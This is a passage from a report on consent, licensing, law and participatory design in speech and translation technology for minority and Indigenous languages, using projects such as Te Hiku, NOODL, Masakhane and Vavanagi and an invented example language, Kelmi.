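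The result is encouraging, but the test used clear English read aloud, and only one in twenty speakers withdrew. In a language with a handful of speakers, one person might account for a fifth of the data. The method also removes traces of who the speakers were while keeping what the recogniser learned about the language. This suits someone worried about privacy, but it doesn't help a community that no longer wants outsiders to have a recogniser for its language. To meet that community's wishes, the developer would have to withdraw the whole model, or at least its support for that language.

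Voice cloning is harder still to undo, because some systems can imitate a person from a sample even if they never trained on that person's voice. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) retrains such a system so that it no longer copies particular speakers, but this reduces how closely it matches everyone else by 2.6%. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) avoids retraining by keeping a list of voices that the system should not imitate, but people must supply a sample of their voice to be listed. Both methods work only in software that includes them, and someone could use a copy that doesn't.

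AIATSIS requires researchers and participants to agree in advance on what will happen to a participant's contributions if they withdraw. An honest Kelmi form would say that the university will delete its own copy and leave the recording out of future models, but can't retrieve copies or change models that others already have.

### What three recent projects did

*Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026) describes a government-funded collection of 42 minority language varieties in Bangladesh. The team held awareness meetings in eight regions, obtained informed consent from all speakers, and showed each finished dataset to community members for acceptance. It then put everything on a public website with "no access restrictions". Rashid plans to use the data for speech synthesis, among other things, but leaves community control and the right to withdraw to "future phases". By then, other people may already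 have copied the recordings.

The data also has a field for the speaker's name. This is a particular problem for Rengmitcha, which has about six speakers left, all over 60, because a stranger could easily connect a voice to a person. Speakers had little occasion to reveal secrets, though, because they translated set Bengali words and sentences and acted out everyday scenes, such as a conversation about lost cattle.

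*The African Languages Lab* (Wang, Ajibola and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest promise about withdrawal. People who contribute through the lab's app have "full revocability rights" and can withdraw consent at any time. But the same consent covers model training and open-source distribution, after which the lab can't get everything back. The app also uses user-approved translations as source sentences for further translations. If someone withdraws a sentence in Twi, another person's Hausa translation of it may remain.

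The lab also merged the app's data with existing collections, including film subtitles and text from the web. The writers of that material never gave consent through the app, so they have no consent to withdraw. The lab controls access to some of its data and reviews who is asking for it and why. This makes withdrawal more realistic, because the lab knows who has a copy.

In *Swivuriso*, Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues (2025) took more care over individual speakers when they collected about 3,000 hours of speech in seven South African languages. Participants signed consent contracts. The team told them to avoid personal content, encrypted their personal details and stored those details separately. An ethical-use statement restricts voice cloning, but the licence on the recordings allows any use, including commercial use, and forbids further legal restrictions. A company that cloned a voice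 could therefore cite the licence in its defence. Marivate and colleagues acknowledge that standard open licences often fail to protect local control. They do not describe a way for participants to withdraw.

None of the three projects describes asking speakers for consent to public release separately from consent to recording. Asking separately would have taken very little effort, and would have allowed a Rengmitcha elder to leave a recording for her grandchildren without making it public.

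### Which rules would work for forty million speakers?

For large languages, official approval often takes the place of community consent. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a Kenyan speech collection, had a national research permit and approval from its host institution's review board. Contributors attended a briefing, could ask questions, and gave consent before they could use the recording app. A review board can check that a form is clear and storage is safe, but it does not represent the speakers of any language.

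Some languages, such as Nigerian Pidgin, may have no body that represents their speakers. The individual protections don't depend on having one. Swivuriso recorded fewer than 2,500 people, and a project of that size could text each of them about a new use of their recordings, however many people speak the language.

| Requirement | Nation of 2,000 with a council | Language of forty million |
|---|---|---|
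| Community consent before recording | Yes | Only from particular groups whose shared knowledge a project records |
| Community ownership of data and models | Yes, if the nation wants it | No obvious owner; a trusted institution could hold them under public rules |
| Separate choices on the individual form | Yes | Yes |
| Community review before release | Yes | A panel of speakers can check for errors and sensitive material, but can't consent for everyone |
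| Fresh consent for each new use | From the council and the speakers | From the recorded speakers |
| Withdrawal, with its limits explained | Yes | Yes |
| No voice cloning without specific consent | Yes | Yes |

Even a small nation may not want this much consultation. Continued consent takes up the time of the few elders who also teach the language, and a developer who calls a meeting about every software update will wear them out. The nation and the developer can agree at the start that a new purpose, a new company or a synthetic voice needs fresh permission, but a routine correction does not.

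The number of speakers is also only a rough guide to which column applies. Kelmi's 9,000 speakers can use most of the left-hand column because their valley has a council. If it had no council, a developer would have to rely on the right-hand column, even though the language is so small that one bad decision could affect every speaker.

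## Can law and licences give communities control?

Law and licences give a community control mainly while the community, or someone it trusts, holds the recordings and decides who gets a copy. No treaty lets a people stop outsiders from using its language. Copyright usually belongs to whoever made the recording, and data protection law protects individual speakers rather than groups. Organisations in New Zealand and Africa have written licences to fill this gap. These licences work best with companies that already intend to follow them, and there is little evidence so far that they have made any company pay.

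### What the UN Declaration promises

The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, has three articles relevant to language data. Article 13 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to revitalise, use, develop and pass on their languages. Article 31, which Te Hiku Media quotes in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, recognises their right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures. Under Article 11, governments should provide redress if outsiders have taken cultural or intellectual property without free, prior and informed consent, and this may include returning it.

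None of these articles clearly gives a people control over its whole language. Article 13 names languages but doesn't mention control, and languages aren't on the long list of things Article 31 lets a people control. The funeral song in Kelmi, the invented language from the mountain valley, easily fits Article 31. A lawyer could argue that Kelmi itself is cultural heritage, but that argument would be harder to make for a thousand recorded sentences about the weather.

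The Declaration is also not a binding treaty, and its duties fall mainly on governments. It has more force in countries that write it into their own law. For example, a 2021 Canadian act requires the federal government to make its laws consistent with the Declaration. Kenya, where researchers first used one of the licences described below, abstained from the 2007 vote on the Declaration.

Indigenous leaders have told a UN expert body that communities should keep control over the recording, storage and use of their languages, according to MultiLingual's *UN Expert Mechanism Sharpens Focus on Indigenous Language Rights*. Two researchers at the United Nations University made a similar case in September 2026, according to UNU's *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples*. These are proposals that a company can ignore without breaking any law.

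### Who has rights in a recording?

Copyright protects works such as a recording, a dictionary or a written story, but not the language itself. This is why the Wikimedia Foundation could refuse to take down its article on palawa kani.

Several people can have rights in one recording. Suppose Mira, the Kelmi speaker from the valley, records her grandmother telling the story about the flood. In many countries, whoever arranges a recording owns the copyright in the sound, so Mira would own it. Her grandmother may own the copyright in the words if she composed the story, and may have separate rights as a performer. If the story is several centuries old, nobody owns the story itself. The valley's council has none of these rights unless somebody transfers them to it.

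When a university or company arranges the recording, it takes Mira's place. It can also ask speakers to sign away their own rights, as the Lakota Language Consortium did. CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, from a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, notes that the creators of a dataset may hold copyright or other property rights that let them set terms for everyone else. A community can therefore get a good deal of legal control over recordings by making them itself or having the collector transfer the copyright in writing. Neither step gives it control over other recordings that people make.

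Data protection law helps individual speakers. In the European Union, a voice recording is personal data if someone can identify the speaker, who can then ask for access to it and sometimes have it deleted. But the EU's regulation does not cover the dead, so it would not support the Mohawk community's objection to synthetic voices based on speakers who had died. Member countries can add their own rules for dead people's data.

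Privacy law also does little about harm to groups. Kukutai (2024), a Māori demographer, argues in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* that individual rights are too limited when technology companies can track whole groups and draw conclusions about them. New Zealand law recognises te reo Māori as a treasure belonging to the Māori people, but the country's Privacy Act recognises no collective right to privacy. Kukutai concludes that communities may be the best defence against misuse of their data.

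### Training on public data

US courts have not settled whether companies may train AI on copyrighted work without permission, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted that training language models on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, though one of them said such copying will often be illegal. The other treated Anthropic's pirated copies of books as a separate matter, and the company later settled those claims for $1.5 billion. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected a fair-use defence from ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. But the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

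A 2019 EU directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (analysing it by computer), unless the copyright owner has opted out. Universities and other research organisations may do this for scientific research even if the owner objects, and a contract can't take that right away. A community that wants to keep its recordings from European researchers therefore has to refuse them access, because a licence that forbids analysis may not be enough.

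In both places, the right to object usually belongs to the copyright owner. A Kelmi speaker whose interview is on a radio station's website can't opt out if the station owns the recording and doesn't object. A company's legal position also depends on how it got its copy, as the Anthropic settlement shows. It is stronger if the company took recordings from an open web page than if it broke into an archive or violated an agreement it signed.

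Fair use would also weaken any licence that relies on copyright. If a company can legally train on a recording without permission, it can ignore the licence's conditions. A signed agreement gives the community a separate claim, but only against whoever signed it.

### How the licences differ

Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes standard open licences, offers CC0, which lets owners give up all their copyright. Anyone can then use the data for anything, without payment or credit. *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) reports that funders often require CC0 for African datasets. A Quechua project in Peru chose it. The alternatives let the people who made the data keep some control.

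| Licence or tool | Who holds the data? | Who may use it? | What do users owe? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga License | Te Hiku, as guardian | People whose requests Te Hiku approves | Respect for Māori protocols; benefits return to the source | Te Hiku can end access or sue over a signed agreement |
| NOODL | The dataset's provider | Anyone who meets the terms for their country | Credit and the same licence on adapted versions; users in rich countries also owe a benefit | The provider would have to sue |
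| Esethu License | The dataset's creators | Researchers, and companies on commercial terms | Foreign companies pay towards new data | The creators would have to sue |
| Traditional Knowledge Labels | Usually a library, museum or archive | Anyone the institution allows | Nothing legally | Nothing legally |
| Mozilla Data Collective | Mozilla hosts it; the provider keeps its rights | Depends on the provider's terms | Depends on the provider's terms | Depends on the provider's terms |
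| CC0 | Anyone with a copy | Anyone | Nothing | There are no copyright terms to break |

Under its *Kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) licence, Te Hiku looks after Māori data without claiming to own it. It does not release the data openly, and it considers requests under Māori custom. Te Hiku calls the licence a work in progress that "will evolve as we see fit". This flexibility suits Te Hiku, but a partner might hesitate to build a product on terms that can change.

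Outsiders can use Te Hiku's software more easily than its recordings. They send audio to Te Hiku's system and receive the results, so they never need a copy of the data. Kukutai explains that they must first sign a binding agreement not to use the system for surveillance, mining Māori data or building their own collections of Māori text or speech. Te Hiku could presumably cut off anyone it caught breaking the agreement, which would be much quicker than suing.

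NOODL, the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, sets different terms for users depending on where they are. The legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino designed it by adding a tier for rich countries to a Creative Commons licence. Users in Africa, or in any other country that the World Bank does not class as high-income, can use the data as long as they give credit and put the same licence on any adapted version. Users elsewhere must also provide a benefit before they start. The dataset's provider chooses the benefit, which could be money, computing, training or a role in developing the software. NOODL does not forbid commercial use.

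The first dataset under NOODL contains speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. The licence was adopted at Maseno University in 2025, according to CIPIT's *NOODL*. Tarkowski reports that people who had helped make the dataset chose the licence in workshops. Most speech projects give their contributors less say. NOODL's designers also offer a "split sheet" for recording who worked on a dataset, their roles and the percentage each contributed. If the dataset brings in money, the sheet could prevent disputes over who should get it.

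The South African company Lelapa AI based its Esethu License on NOODL but distinguishes between users in Africa and users elsewhere. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) describes a cycle in which companies pay for a licence and the fees fund more speech recordings, while researchers keep broad access. Lelapa tried it with a collection of isiXhosa speech. The company's *A Global First* describes the arrangement as making sure that foreign companies "pay it forward". Spending the fees on more data helps developers, but a speaker might have preferred a share of the money.

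Traditional Knowledge Labels are for cases where an institution already has the recordings and the community has no legal right to them. They are digital tags that show where material came from and how the community wants people to treat it. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have labelled wax cylinder recordings from 1890 that the Library of Congress holds. Kukutai acknowledges that nobody can enforce the labels in court, but says they help researchers and institutions that want to do the right thing. A program that downloads audio in bulk will probably save the files without their labels.

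The Mozilla Data Collective is a website where providers share datasets on terms they choose. It hosts the Dholuo recordings under NOODL, but also isiXhosa speech from Common Voice under CC0. A company that dislikes Lelapa's terms for isiXhosa can start with the Common Voice recordings instead. Anyone who downloads those recordings also agrees not to identify the speakers, according to Mozilla Data Collective's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0*. That agreement is between Mozilla and the downloader, so someone who gets a copy from a friend may never have agreed to it. Privacy law may still protect the speakers.

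### Two companies want the same recordings

Suppose the Kelmi valley is in an African country that the World Bank does not class as high-income, and a local university has 200 hours of transcribed Kelmi speech. A Californian company wants to use it for a voice assistant in 300 languages. A four-person start-up in the nearest city wants to use it for a phone line that gives farmers maize prices.

Under CC0, the company and the start-up can both download the recordings the same afternoon. The company already has engineers and computers, and may have its assistant working in Kelmi within months. The start-up may still be looking for money to rent computers, and by the time it launches, farmers may already be asking the company's assistant about maize. Speakers would get a useful tool quickly and free of charge, but the company would have no obligation to keep it running.

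Under NOODL, the start-up can begin immediately, but the company first has to ask the university what it owes. If the university and the valley council settle on a fee of $30,000, the company can pay, bargain or drop Kelmi from its list. At $15 per person, the rate in the Nigerian speech translation project, that fee would pay 2,000 people to record about 250 sentences each, before any other costs.

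The company could easily drop Kelmi, which has only 9,000 speakers, because it would still have 299 languages and very few customers would notice. Dholuo's five million speakers give its providers much more bargaining power, so the same licence may earn money for a large language but keep a small one out of the product.

The Esethu and NOODL licences would treat these two companies in much the same way, but they differ on others. Under NOODL, a start-up in Bolivia would owe no benefit. Neither would a large Chinese company, as Tarkowski found that China was outside the paying tier as of April 2026. Esethu would treat both as foreign. Lelapa's researchers had argued for drawing the line at Africa because power is also unequal within the global South. The Chinese case supports their argument, but the same rule would give the Bolivian start-up no better terms than the large Chinese company.

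If the university followed Te Hiku's example, it would ask both companies what they planned to do. It might turn away the start-up if its next customer was the secret police, and work with the Californian company on software for hospitals. Judging requests by their purpose is better suited to preventing harm than a rule based on geography, but someone has to read every request and be willing to refuse some.

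The company could also try to avoid the NOODL payment by downloading the recordings through an office in the start-up's country, or by buying the start-up. NOODL's terms also apply to any corrected transcripts the start-up publishes. It is less clear whether a trained speech recogniser counts as an adapted version of the recordings. If it doesn't, the start-up could sell its recogniser to the company without either of them owing the valley anything.

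### Do restrictions hurt the people they are meant to help?

Advocates of open data objected to NOODL because they thought it would close off a shared resource. Tarkowski replies that it is neither proprietary nor closed. Whether it counts as open depends on the definition. The widely used Open Definition does not allow licences to discriminate against any person or group, which NOODL does deliberately. Omino says the language communities she consulted do want to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them".

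Restricted data is harder for other researchers to check. Under NOODL, a German student who wants to repeat a Kenyan team's experiment would have to provide a benefit before she could begin. The provider could ask for something small, such as a copy of her results. Esethu's research access is meant to avoid this problem. Even so, she would have to write to the provider and wait for an answer, and the provider may have stopped replying when its grant ended.

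Datasets with different licences are also difficult to combine. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) examines this problem for African languages. Suppose a developer wants to merge Dholuo speech under NOODL with corrected transcripts under the Creative Commons share-alike licence. Each licence requires adapted versions to keep its own terms, but the Creative Commons licence does not allow the developer to add NOODL's payment requirement for users in rich countries. The developer can keep the two collections in separate folders, but can't legally publish a merged version without permission from one of the owners. Data for these languages is already scarce, and each new licence can make some of it harder to combine.

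Local developers may also lose out. A Kenyan founder who registers her company in the United States to attract investors could fall into NOODL's paying tier. A project that refuses to use CC0 may lose a funder that insists on it. Okorie wants funders to be less prescriptive, but she also found that many NLP researchers in her workshops were using open licences without fully understanding them, a problem that more complicated licences will not ease.

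The main reply is that open data already favours some people over others. Tarkowski argues that companies with money and computers can combine an open dataset with their other assets and reach African customers before a local firm can. In his slides, Te Hiku's Keoni Mahelona compares putting Indigenous data into Common Voice with putting artefacts into museums in the eighteenth century. He also mentions national parks, which governments justified as a public good while taking Indigenous land.

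This is a strong argument for letting communities choose, but weaker evidence that restrictions help local firms. The head start in the Kelmi example helps little if the start-up can't afford computers, and NOODL doesn't get it any unless a foreign user agrees to provide them. Nobody seems to have compared how local companies fare after open and restricted releases. Farmers in the valley may also care more about learning the price of maize than about who tells them.

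Scrapers are a more serious problem, because they copy everything they find, whatever its licence. The people who do follow the rules are often the ones the rules were supposed to help. Masakhane, for example, gave up the JW300 religious texts over copyright. In *The NOODL license*, one of the licence's designers traces its origins to that episode. NOODL also relies on copyright, but copyright held by African researchers.

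A licence works better if the data is behind a login or an application form. Tarkowski says that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, lets providers review requests and monitor use. The provider then has a list of who agreed to the terms, which it can use if the data is misused. But one approved user can still leak the whole collection, and a login doesn't protect recordings that are already available elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, got its te reo recordings from the web without needing anything from Te Hiku.

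### Has anyone paid or been made to stop?

No court appears to have enforced any of these language-data licences, though courts have enforced similar conditions in open-source software licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court ruled that someone who broke the terms of an open licence for model-train software could be infringing copyright. A community could use the same argument if it owned the copyright, could show that a company had copied its data, and could pay for a lawyer. Showing the copying may be the hardest part, because a speech recogniser does not contain a list of the recordings it was trained on. EU law now requires makers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, but a few hundred hours of Kelmi recordings could easily be too little to appear in it.

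There is also little evidence of shared benefits. Tarkowski found NOODL in use for only one dataset, thought its benefit-sharing rules needed more work, and left open what a community could do if a company broke them. He was writing for the Mozilla Foundation, whose projects supported NOODL's development, so he had no obvious reason to understate its success. Lelapa's explanation of how its payments are supposed to work doesn't show that a foreign company has made one. The best evidence of control is that Te Hiku has turned companies away and kept its recordings, which it could do because it already held them.

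Besides a good licence, such an arrangement needs somebody to store the data, answer requests, decide what a fair benefit is and notice when a user breaks the terms. Marivate, who works at Lelapa and the University of Pretoria and strongly influenced NOODL, accepts that this takes time and trust, which limits how quickly projects can grow. Te Hiku's slides list $15 million in funding, which few language communities could hope to raise.

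Some organisations now promote data commons as a way to give communities control. The Living Library, a website run by the New York research centre The GovLab, defines these as arrangements through which a community decides together how others may access and use its data, and receives some of the benefits. A commons can still use a licence, but it also needs people with the authority to make decisions. According to The Living Library, speakers at a GovLab webinar in August 2026 presented data commons as a middle path to communities' control of their own data.

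On 22 September 2026, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab held a meeting on Indigenous data commons in New York during the UN General Assembly. The GovLab (2026) had announced it as a 90-minute, invitation-only lunch for about 15 to 20 Indigenous data experts and current or potential partners. UNESCO published the conclusions on 21 October. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), these were that Indigenous peoples should have real decision-making power from the earliest stages of a system's design, and sustained support for the projects they lead. The meeting created no binding rules. AIthropology Lab also questions having a technology company as a host. Mapuche leaders took that company, Microsoft, to court over Windows.

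The three hosts also run an incubator for Indigenous data commons. It received 180 applications from Indigenous-led teams in more than 50 countries, and offers five or six of those teams six months of online training and mentoring.

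## Do participatory projects give speakers what they want?

Some participatory projects, in which speakers do more than supply data, have built tools that speakers asked for, but few report whether anyone uses the results. The clearest success is a program that a Canadian government laboratory made, at the request of an immersion school, to help learners build Mohawk verbs. Hula speakers in Papua New Guinea started and run their own project and have translated over 12,000 sentences, but do not have a translation tool yet. A project for Tamazight, which has over 40 million speakers, was warmly received, but only 66 people contributed translations.

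### Five levels of participation

Researchers can call almost any project that involves speakers "community-based". Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) warn in *Vavanagi* that this label can hide who makes the decisions. They ask who started a project, who sets its goals and methods, who runs it day to day, and who owns and controls the data. The answers place the project at one of five levels. The table uses the example of a university that wants to build a speech recogniser for Kelmi, an invented language.

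| Level | Who decides | Kelmi example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consultation | Outsiders ask community members for their views, then run the project themselves | The university discusses its plan with the valley council and sends its own staff |
| 2. Recruitment | Community members supply data or feedback, and outsiders plan and run the work | The university pays 50 speakers to record sentences |
| 3. Local operation | Community members run the daily work, but outsiders designed it | A Kelmi team finds the speakers and manages the recording |
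| 4. Co-design | Outsiders usually start the project, but the community's priorities substantially change it | The council would rather have a searchable archive, so the university builds one |
| 5. Community governance | The community starts, designs and runs the project, and controls the data | The council decides to build an archive and hires the university to help |

A project's four answers can fit different levels, although the scale is based on the assumption that they usually go together. A council could start a project and then let a company keep the recordings, or it could take control of data from a project that a university began. The scale also measures power rather than results, so a level 5 project can still produce something nobody uses. Of the projects they list, Olewale and colleagues put only their own at level 5. They put projects on Tsuut'ina in Canada and Nafsan in Vanuatu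 at level 4, and one on Khinalug, a language of Azerbaijan, at level 2.

### Who chose the aim?

That project, Vavanagi, began in a WhatsApp group. Hula has about 10,000 speakers, and many of them keep in touch through a WhatsApp community with separate groups for canoe racing, church, history and language. Members of the language group were discussing how long it was taking to translate the Bible, and wondered whether AI could speed it up. They needed translated sentences to train the AI, so one member, who had a technical background but was not a web developer, used AI coding tools to build a website for collecting them. The technology has cost less than $20 in total.

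An administrator loads English sentences, 77 translators put them into Hula, and four reviewers, who already ran the WhatsApp group, approve the translations or return them with comments. The first 2,000 sentences took two weeks and the next 1,500 took three days. Hula speakers chose Bible translation as the aim, though outsiders who distrust missionary organisations might not have. The group also plans a voice translator for use in markets.

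In Canada, the initiative came from the government. Its 2017 budget gave the National Research Council (NRC) $6 million over three years to develop technology for Indigenous languages. Brian Maracle, also known as Owennatékha, directs a Mohawk immersion school for adults in Ontario. He recalls in APTN News' *Six Nations works with National Research Council to digitize languages* that the NRC called "out of the blue" to ask whether it could help.

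Maracle asked for a program that conjugates verbs. A Mohawk verb can express a whole sentence in one word, and it combines with 72 pronoun prefixes. *The Indigenous Languages Technology project at NRC Canada* (Kuhn, Davis and colleagues, 2020) explains that even common verbs have millions of forms, far too many to print. The school's staff supplied hundreds of verbs in a spreadsheet, and its teachers checked the output. The program now has versions for two dialects, which together can produce over 100,000 forms. A teacher of Michif, the language of the Métis people, then asked for one too.

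People wrote the program's rules by hand, so it needed a textbook and the teachers' knowledge but no large collection of recordings. This avoided most of the consent problems of training data. On the five-level scale, the project would probably reach level 4 rather than level 5 because the government started it, but the NRC had asked an open question and was willing to build whatever the answer required.

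Researchers in northern Australia also spoke to the community first, but with a much worse result. *Learning From Failure* (Le Ferrand, Bird and Besacier, 2022) describes their work with speakers of Kunwok, whose main dialect is Kunwinjku. The traditional owners of the land said they cared about passing on knowledge and getting access to material that outsiders had made. The researchers obtained permission, found participants through an art centre and a ranger organisation, and paid six people the usual rate for language work. But the task they gave the participants had little to do with either concern.

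An app played a Kunwok word, then a phrase from a recording, and the participant had to press a button to indicate whether the phrase contained the word. The answers were meant to help a computer learn to transcribe Kunwok without anyone having to write. One man thought the researchers were testing his memory. Another made up a story that linked the word to the phrase, and gave a thumbs-up if the link came easily.

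Only one of the six understood the task straight away, and even he kept adding explanations. In one example, the word meant "we follow it" and the phrase meant "we followed the road", and the researchers had not decided whether verbs that differed only in tense counted as a match. They also struggled to explain the task in Kunwok, which lacks words for "word" and "sentence".

The software caused part of the problem. In the second trial, only about 10% of the phrases contained the word, so people spent most of their time rejecting bad guesses. But participants were also confused in the first trial, where the figure was 57%. Le Ferrand and colleagues suggest several improvements to the app but conclude that none would fix the main problem, which was that the task served outsiders' aims. The participants thought the researchers had come to learn the language, so they tried to teach them. Results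 from six people can't show that such tasks fail everywhere, but these researchers had permission, local partners and a budget to pay people, and most participants still didn't find the work worthwhile.

### Who takes part?

Masakhane, the network of African NLP researchers, is the best-known participatory project in the field. It began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) describes how it let anyone join, whatever their qualifications, and taught newcomers to train translation models on free online computers. Members voted on meeting agendas. Within a year it had over 400 participants from at least 20 countries.

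Thirty-three members produced 46 benchmarks, which are published models and test scores that later researchers can try to improve on. Most were for translation from English, into 39 African languages in all. Members worked on whichever languages they valued most. Others created new data. A group of Nigerians translated their own writing, including undergraduate theses, into Yoruba and Igbo.

Speakers on the team also exposed bad translations. In ten days, 11 volunteers corrected 707 translations in nine languages, often with help from family or friends. BLEU, the usual automatic score, measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. On religious text like the training data, the Nigerian Pidgin model scored 23 and the Yoruba model scored 39. On a COVID-19 questionnaire, measured against the volunteers' corrections, the Pidgin model scored 3 and the Yoruba model scored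 86. Researchers who spoke neither language would have seen only the religious scores and might have thought the two models were fairly similar.

Masakhane's members may not represent other speakers of their languages. The network's founding paper, *Masakhane* (2020), lists three goals: to build a community of African NLP researchers, to give researchers data and new problems, and to find good ways of working together online. These goals are sensible for a research network, but they don't include building a translator for patients or farmers. The members' votes show what they wanted to work on, but many other speakers of their languages have never heard of NLP.

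Awal, the Tamazight project, tried to reach the general public. Tamazight, also called Amazigh or Berber, is spoken across North Africa, and Catalonia has over 100,000 speakers. Three Catalan nonprofits launched a website in 2024 where people could translate sentences, earn points and compete on a leaderboard. *Awal* (Öktem and Boudichat, 2025) reports that 286 people had registered by June 2025, but only 66 had translated anything. In 18 months the project collected 6,421 translation pairs and three hours of speech. Over half of the pairs and about an hour of the speech came from the launch weekend.

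Öktem and Boudichat interviewed promoters and contributors to find out why. The main reason was that people did not trust their own writing. Most speakers never learned Tifinagh, the script that Morocco made official in 2003. Some regularly wrote Tamazight to their families in Latin letters, but considered this too informal for a website that would store and display it. Many people also mix in words from Moroccan Arabic or the language of the country they live in, and finding a Tamazight equivalent can require an expert.

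The organisers had tried to welcome every dialect by letting people label their contributions by dialect. But many speakers abroad did not know the Moroccan standard, and academics recommended against any dialect labels. The publicity was mostly in Catalan, so it did little to reach speakers in Morocco, France or Belgium. Morocco's Royal Institute of Amazigh Culture, which developed the standard, never replied to several requests to collaborate.

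Awal collected speech through Common Voice by asking people to read sentences aloud, so the option to record speech didn't help people who can't read Tamazight. The low figures are therefore weak evidence about whether people want the technology.

The Puno Quechua project in Peru dealt with this better by letting participants either read sentences aloud or answer questions in their own words. Most of the language's roughly 465,000 speakers cannot read or write it because their schools taught in Spanish. Each method produced about 35 hours of speech, but writing was still a problem because somebody had to transcribe the answers before volunteers could validate them. According to *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua*, volunteers validated about 30 hours of the read speech but only about five hours of the answers.

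Few people stayed to the end there too. In the campaign of January and February 2026, 396 people registered, 151 contributed and 31 finished. The 70 hours include recordings from earlier releases, so those 151 people did not record all 70.

In both projects, a small group of enthusiasts did much of the work. Marivate warns that global volunteer projects may also over-represent speakers who live abroad or have good internet access. Öktem and Boudichat accept that most of Awal's data came from linguists, academics and activists, and recommend concentrating on these contributors for now. They can build a first dataset while the project helps everyone else gain confidence in writing.

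This is sensible if the aim is to collect as much text as possible. But a translation system trained on activists' careful Tamazight may not work for someone who mixes in Arabic, and the activists will have decided which words count as correct. Öktem and Boudichat also suggest accepting audio on the Awal site, which seems more likely to bring in ordinary speakers. Under a similar plan for Vavanagi, elders would answer aloud and younger people, who are often better with computers but less fluent, would write down the answers.

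### Does anyone use the tools, and do the projects last?

| Project | Did speakers choose the aim? | Who holds the data? | Does anyone use the tool? | Did it outlive its first funding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masakhane | Members did | Anyone can download it | Use by ordinary speakers not reported | The network still exists |
| Vavanagi | Yes | The community, in a Google cloud database | No translator yet | Members pay for the translations; too early to tell |
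| Awal | Three nonprofits did, one of them Amazigh | Anyone can download it | The site has a translator, but its use is not reported | Not reported |
| Puno Quechua | The team assessed community needs, but the findings are not reported | Anyone can download it | Not reported | Too early to tell |
| Canadian project | Teachers chose several of the tools | Communities; the NRC claims no ownership | Yes, but without figures | Yes, on later grants |
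| Kunwok app | No | Not reported | Only in the trials | The researchers decided to rethink the task |

The best evidence of use comes from Canada. Kuhn and colleagues report that members of the SENĆOŦEN-speaking community on Vancouver Island found typing much easier once their phones could suggest words. The National Research Council of Canada (NRC) also made software for read-along books, which highlight each word as a recording plays, and the team struggled to keep up with requests for it. But these are the developers' own accounts. The NRC's *Fact sheet* describes the books as very helpful to teachers and students but does not give the number of users.

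Checking whether a tool is useful doesn't have to be expensive. In *Evaluating Indigenous language speech synthesis for education*, Chan and Hammerly (2025) had two groups of Ojibwe teachers try a synthetic voice and then spend two hours planning a lesson around it. A workshop like this can show whether teachers have any reason to use the voice, though not how many people will use it.

The Puno Quechua speech recogniser could be practical. It gets about 3% of words wrong on unscripted speech from the project, but about 27% on recordings from radio and social media. Meta's large recogniser does slightly better on those recordings, at about 24%, but needs around 15 times as much memory. The Quechua recogniser can run on ordinary computers. But a transcript is little use to someone who can't read Quechua. The researchers hope to build voice input for phones, which would let people speak to an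 app instead of typing.

The Canadian project nearly ended for lack of money. Its budget funding ran out in 2020, and the NRC then paid for the work itself. Research Money's *How a team of researchers developed technologies to help revitalize Indigenous languages* (2021) reported that the project might close the following March. If it closed, the team planned to release all its software as open source so that communities could continue on their own. A language school would still need someone to repair the software when phones or web browsers changed.

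Work on synthetic voices in Mohawk, Plains Cree and SENĆOŦEN received new funding in 2022. According to the National Research Council of Canada (NRC), teachers worried that their students heard too little of the language outside class, so the first planned use was a verb program that speaks. A further grant of $308,017 ran from January 2023 to November 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Speech Generation for Indigenous Language Education*. *Supporting SENCOTEN Language Documentation Efforts with Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) describes the later use of synthetic speech to help train a speech recogniser. The NRC wants other communities eventually to be able to make such voices without its help or extra money.

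Vavanagi is much less exposed to budget cuts because it costs so little, but it has only one administrator. If that person loses interest, somebody else has to know how the website works. The community decides who gets a copy of the data, but Google stores it.

### Unpaid work, decisions already made and slowness

Marivate, a long-standing participant in African NLP, complains that language work often goes unpaid and that volunteers get tired and drop out. Masakhane relied on volunteers, and even the Canadian project, which had $6 million, had a volunteer Indigenous advisory committee. One reply is that volunteers benefit in other ways. In a survey of Masakhane participants, 86.5% said the network had helped them find mentors or collaborators, and more than ten members went on to publish research. Finding mentors and publishing are a reasonable return for a student who wants a career in NLP,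 but they are probably less useful to an elder who spends a week correcting translations.

Vavanagi pays translators 0.10 Papua New Guinean kina per sentence, so the whole collection would cost about 1,200 kina. Villagers do most of the translating, while Hula speakers in towns, who tend to have more money but use the language less, contribute 10 to 100 kina each. This arrangement gives people in towns a way to take part. But it also means Hula speakers pay one another for data that a company might otherwise have to buy, so releasing the data later without conditions would subsidise the company.

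Gerry Lawson, who sat on the Canadian advisory committee, told Research Money that every bit of funding for a federal department is funding that a community doesn't get. But he thought that people in communities were too busy to work on something that might take five, ten or fifteen years to succeed, while the NRC had the time and the money. By this argument, a government should fund engineers and a school should tell them what to build.

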